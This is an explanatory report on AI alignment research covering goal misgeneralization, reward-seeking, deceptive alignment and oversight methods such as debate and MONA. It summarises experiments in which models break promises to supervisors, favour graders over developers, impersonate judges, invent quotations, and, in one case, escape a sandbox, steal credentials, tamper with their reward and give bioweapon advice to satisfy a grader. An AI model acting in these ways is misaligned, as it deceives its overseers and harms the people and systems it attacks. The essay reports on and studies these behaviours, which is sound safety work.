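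This works well for CoinRun, where the scoring function is a line of code that rewards touching the coin, but badly for human ratings. In the 2022 merge story, the scoring function could be "how useful the pull request is, as judged by a programmer", in which case the ratings were right and the AI learned the wrong goal from them. It could equally be "whether a programmer clicks merge", in which case the AI is doing what its designers rewarded. Both functions give the same scores throughout training. They differ only in how they would score situations that never arose in training, such as a merge after a bribe, and those hypothetical scores can't have affected what the AI learned.

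*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes classifying a failure by its main cause, either incorrect training rewards or inductive biases. That avoids the question of imaginary ratings, but the 2025 story has no obvious main cause, because both the flawed ratings and the way the AI generalized from them contributed. It is usually more useful to ask what the raters could see and which situations training left out, because those questions have answers that suggest what to change.

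### Does reward become the goal?

Another challenge, aimed at step 3, is that a system can reliably earn reward without having any notion of reward. Alex Turner made this point in 2022, before joining Google DeepMind, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites him for it. On this view, reward is better understood as something that changes a system than as something the system seeks. When a coding AI earns reward, training strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded code. If that processing was about finding the bug, the AI gets better at finding bugs. It becomes more interested in approval only if thoughts of approval were already helping to produce its code.

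Training selects for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as working code, just as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. This weakens the common reply that selecting for high reward should eventually produce systems that seek it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet most people care about many things more than about having as many descendants as possible.

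This is a good argument against assuming that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. It is less effective against the merge story, because the click on the button, like working code, is an event in the world that accompanies reward, and an AI could learn to pursue either for the same reasons. But the argument does remove any special reason to think that the AI had to learn to pursue approval.

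It also fits language models less well than agents that start with no knowledge. A language model has read about rewards, raters and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about what a grader wants can occur early and training can strengthen them. What a model reads about these topics seems to affect its behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic described preliminary work in which they trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without demonstrating it. Such training could make reward hacking more or less common.

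### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure the tendency directly. They studied graders, which score a model's outputs. In their experiments, the grader was an automated process. A model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to create cases where the rewards differed from what the developers wanted.

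They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users or developers who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy writes code in the style it learned that the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave differently.

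The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right one, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

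They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep its word or break it to finish the task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40 | 87 |
| Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24 | 9 |

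The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to prioritize its scorer over its developers, and it goes well beyond the evidence from game-playing agents. Still, the grader scored code automatically, and the same model might attend to a user's satisfaction in ordinary chat. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues a good score as an end in itself from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Nobody has shown that the original rewards were correct, so the result doesn't separate goal misgeneralization from specification gaming.

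Højmark and colleagues also explain why varied training might not help here as it did in CoinRun. Moving the coin distinguishes an agent that has learned to reach the coin from one that has learned to run right. But a model that correctly predicts its grader's judgments scores well in every graded situation, however many the developers add.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency, though unevenly. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. They also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

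Anthropic took this further in August 2026 with *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack.

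That is uncomfortably close to step 5, since the model used drastic means to get a good score. But its environments had rewarded cheating, so the case resembles the 2025 story far more than the 2022 one, in which every rating was correct. The model also behaved well in tests that lacked a clear grader or a misaligned way to score highly. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself.

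### Hidden long-term goals

The main concern in Google DeepMind's plan is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its designers do not want, hides this, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. The 2022 paper illustrates the same concern with two very capable systems, one that does what its designers intend and one that has a different goal but behaves well for as long as that serves its purpose, because it knows it may be shut down if it misbehaves. Both act identically in training, so even perfect ratings of their behaviour could not distinguish them.

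According to the plan, deceptive alignment requires three things. First, specification gaming has to reward some unwanted goal, which the plan rates as likely because flawed specifications are so common. Second, the system must be able to plan towards goals as it works, which the plan rates as very likely as capabilities improve. Third, goal misgeneralization has to turn the unwanted goal into a long-term one. This last step is the least certain, and the plan rates it "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the system's inductive biases and where people use it. The plan treats the step as a real possibility because models tend to learn general, high-level concepts, and a goal framed in such concepts might extend naturally over longer periods. As of 2025, though, Google DeepMind had not seen goal misgeneralization produce a long-term goal.

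Anthropic's model seems to have pursued reward only within each episode, so it does not supply the missing case. But Anthropic's researchers report that the model's misalignment was very hard to detect with ordinary tests of behaviour. A system deliberately hiding a long-term goal could be even harder to catch, so the lack of observed cases is less reassuring than it would be for a failure that people could easily see.

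## Amplified oversight as an answer to the limits of raters

A reviewer may approve code with a hidden vulnerability because the AI that wrote it has information the reviewer lacks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind proposes closing that gap. Its ideal is informed oversight, in which people know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always judge correctly whether to endorse it. This would let them rule out misalignment.

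What the AI "knew" includes every intrinsic reason for the output, even one it couldn't put into words. An AI asked whether its plan has harmful side effects might give an answer it knows is false, but a fully informed overseer would also know it was false. Informed oversight would not catch side effects that the AI had failed to foresee. Google DeepMind classes these as mistakes, not misalignment.

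Amplified oversight has a more modest aim because it deals with one output at a time. It uses AI to help a person give feedback as good as they would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for that output and had unlimited time to reflect. Nobody could confirm that a rater had met this standard, so researchers can only show that a method improves people's judgments.

### From demonstrations to debate

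When people can do a task, they can demonstrate it and train the model to imitate them. But demonstrations are expensive and don't show how one answer compares with another. In RLHF, raters only compare answers, which is usually easier than writing good ones.

Raters still have to notice what is wrong with an answer, and a critique written by another AI can help. The plan cites a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues in which people caught more bugs in AI-written code when they had such critiques. But the critique may be wrong, and the rater may not be able to tell. In debate, two copies of the AI point out flaws in each other's output to a judge, so each can answer a misleading critique from the other.

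Google DeepMind illustrates this with an AI that writes legal contracts thousands of pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that such a contract did what the client wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether they were faulty. If the second AI cites a clause that cancels a right the client asked for, the first AI can cite another clause that restores it, and the person then has two clauses to read.

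A rater can confirm a flaw the critic points out much more easily than the absence of flaws. If the critic reports no flaws, the rater has to trust that it searched well and reported everything it found. Debate addresses this by rewarding the critic for winning, so training favours critics that find real flaws, provided the judge can recognise them.

The judge also needs to follow only one path through the argument. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument goes five levels deep, that is one path out of 100,000. A good opponent steers the debate towards the weakest claim. In theory, with perfect play on both sides, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

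### Ignorance and bias

Raters are sometimes unable to judge an output, like the evaluators who saw the hovering robot hand through a camera. They can also be biased about outputs they are able to judge. According to the plan, egocentric bias, a tendency to favour one's own views, may lead raters to encourage sycophancy, and tired or careless raters may favour longer outputs, a preference that a reward model can then learn and exaggerate.

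Debate is an answer to the first problem. It has more to offer on misconceptions like the hardest ones in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, where raters may not know the relevant facts, than on the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, which Wei and colleagues' models accepted when a mathematician endorsed it. Any rater can see that this claim is false, so an AI that points this out adds nothing. If a rater still prefers to humour the mathematician, more information won't remove that bias.

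The two problems overlap when raters are tired, since pointing them to a few lines saves them effort. For bias more generally, Google DeepMind suggests avoiding situations where it is extreme, or modelling the bias and correcting for it. If developers knew that raters gave an extra point to answers they agreed with, the developers could subtract that point. But it is hard to tell how much of a rating comes from bias, and a crude correction would also penalise agreement with users who are right.

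### When a lie is hard to refute

Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one without being caught. Otherwise a dishonest debater can win by making arguments that its opponent can't answer in time. For example, a debater might rely on a claim in one line of argument and deny it in another, and a judge who follows only one of them would miss the contradiction. Researchers have proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent can erase the debater's memory of the debate so far and then ask about the claim, which exposes contradictions.

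Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of whether a number is prime. A computer can quickly establish that a huge number isn't prime without finding its factors. But a dishonest debater can call it prime and split that into thousands of smaller claims that a certain range contains no factor. At least one of these is false, but neither debater can work out which, so the honest debater can't show the judge a specific error.

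In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate, the opponent instead estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true. If one claim in a hundred is false and nobody can tell which, the opponent can rate each of them 99% likely. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is wrong, but it can't know because of its own obfuscation. The method's guarantee covers only problems that can be broken down so that, roughly, small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler method with a stronger guarantee, but for the same class of problems.

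An AI might reach a good judgment from statistical patterns that have no short description in words, so it may not be able to give an argument for it. Google DeepMind accepts that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but most of its methods, including debate, depend on explanations.

### What happened in the experiments

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions, with language models as both debaters and judges. In some sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On those sets, debate usually worked better than asking the judge directly, though letting the judge read the article worked better still.

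Debate helped judges much less when they had the same information as the debaters. Four models judged debates between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. GPT-3.5 judged significantly better with a debate than without one, but Gemini Pro 1.0 did not, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse with a debate, though it was as capable as the debaters, so debate had no difference in ability to make up for.

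Debate compared more favorably with a single persuasive adviser. When one AI chose an answer and argued for it unopposed, judges were as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, though they also accepted fewer right ones. That is useful against approval-seeking, but Kenton and colleagues only prompted the models to debate, and training them to do so could make them more persuasive without making them more honest.

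In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about texts that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4%. Because the debaters had information the judge lacked, the study leaves open whether training debaters helps a judge who has the information but can't reason through it.

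In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more direct test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge scored solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

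Without a critic, the solver soon learned to game the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward. Avoiding the later decline matters more than this modest 2.1-point gain, because in real use developers may have no correct answers for deciding when to stop training.

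However, debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and almost always won, because the judge favoured long ones. This resembles the length bias that the plan attributes to tired raters, but here the critic exploited it. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default.

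The critic also didn't become honest in the ordinary sense. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for defeating the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Debate can evidently improve the solver's answers even when the arguments are poor. But the experiments used mathematics problems, which have definite answers, and the researchers left sycophancy to future work.

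AI judges may also be a poor guide to how people would respond. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved human judgments but had mixed effects on weaker models. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

One critic of Google DeepMind's plan argued that no study of current systems could settle whether debate will work on much stronger ones, because even if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one today, that could change. A co-author of the plan replied to the critic's wider doubts by citing theorems that, roughly, show honesty is always a winning strategy in debate games if the models are capable enough. The co-author conceded that the strategies models learn in training can differ from the best ones.

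Present results can't be safely extended to all levels of ability, and the theorems rest on idealised judges. Experiments can still show that a particular form of debate fails, as they did when the critic had no word limit. In the 2024 experiments, stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate judgments, which is weak evidence that debate may improve as models do.

### Helping human raters

Researchers have also tested simpler ways to combine people and AI. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several human raters was right 80.6%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy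 to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with those harder sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved average accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but led people to accept its errors when it was wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments avoided this problem but didn't clearly improve average accuracy. This test used a single round between untrained debaters, so it provides little evidence about debate as a training method.

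Combined accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters had seen the quotations. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the unassisted votes used for comparison were collected earlier. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved enough to bring combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

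Later studies found less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points from combining human and AI judgments. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a project led by Jain after the Google DeepMind study, Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgments on 3,957 items, including unsafe actions and deceptive outputs. On 12.7% of the items, a group of three raters was right and the AI was wrong. Always trusting the right source would therefore have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but the methods Shi and colleagues tried captured little of this gain.

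People were less likely to correct the AI when they had its help. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong. When that model offered them up to three possible answers with reasons, the figure fell to 20.6%. A second form of help, using another model, showed a similar drop. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't establish cause, but it fits Jain and colleagues' finding that people defer to AI explanations. If this carries over to training, a badly designed assistant could lead raters to approve more errors, even if their average accuracy went up.

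### Approval at each step

A model can also game its reward through a series of actions that each look harmless. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that aims to prevent this without making the overseer better at detecting it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an action for results that come much later. MONA instead gives each action only its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

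The coding AI plants a vulnerability so that it can later deploy code without review. Ordinary training could reinforce this step because of the later deployments. Under MONA, those deployments would add nothing to the step's reward, so the AI would gain from planting the vulnerability only if doing so brought immediate reward or the overseer approved of it at the time.

MONA therefore deliberately trains a model to earn approval. It doesn't prevent flattery, which can win approval in a single step, and it still needs raters who can judge each step well. It may also make the model less capable. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the model still has an incentive to carry out long plans, but only those whose benefits the overseer can recognise and forecast.

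### Training for new situations

Google DeepMind intends amplified oversight to address specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization. In the 2022 "merge" story, programmers already judge every pull request correctly. A debate opponent would find no flaw in useful code, even if the AI had written it only to get someone to click the "merge" button. A rater who understood all the AI's reasons might object, but debate about the code alone wouldn't reveal those reasons.

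Robust training is the part of the plan relevant to goal misgeneralization, though Google DeepMind links the two only indirectly, through distribution shift. Developers look for situations where the model might behave badly and train it to behave well in them. They could give the coding AI chances to get a merge without writing useful code, and reward it for not taking them. People or other AI systems can search for such situations, focusing on those where the model seems uncertain or a failure would be especially harmful.

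Full amplified oversight would take too many resources to use for all this training, so the plan uses less resource-intensive AI judges for most cases and has them refer doubtful ones to better oversight. The judge could be an earlier model that developers believe is aligned. But a judge may have weaknesses that the new model learns to exploit, or may itself be misaligned and let bad behaviour pass. The plan therefore recommends testing the judge on planted failures and checking the finished model with methods that weren't used in training. It also includes safeguards in case the model is misaligned anyway.

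Some situations may be impossible to create in advance. For example, a deceptively aligned model could misbehave only after seeing the factors of a particular huge number, which developers can't supply if nobody has found them. The plan suggests altering the model's internal activations to imitate its response to such evidence, then training it to behave well in that state. Developers would have to avoid accidentally making the model believe they wanted the bad behaviour, since training would then punish it for doing what it believed they wanted.
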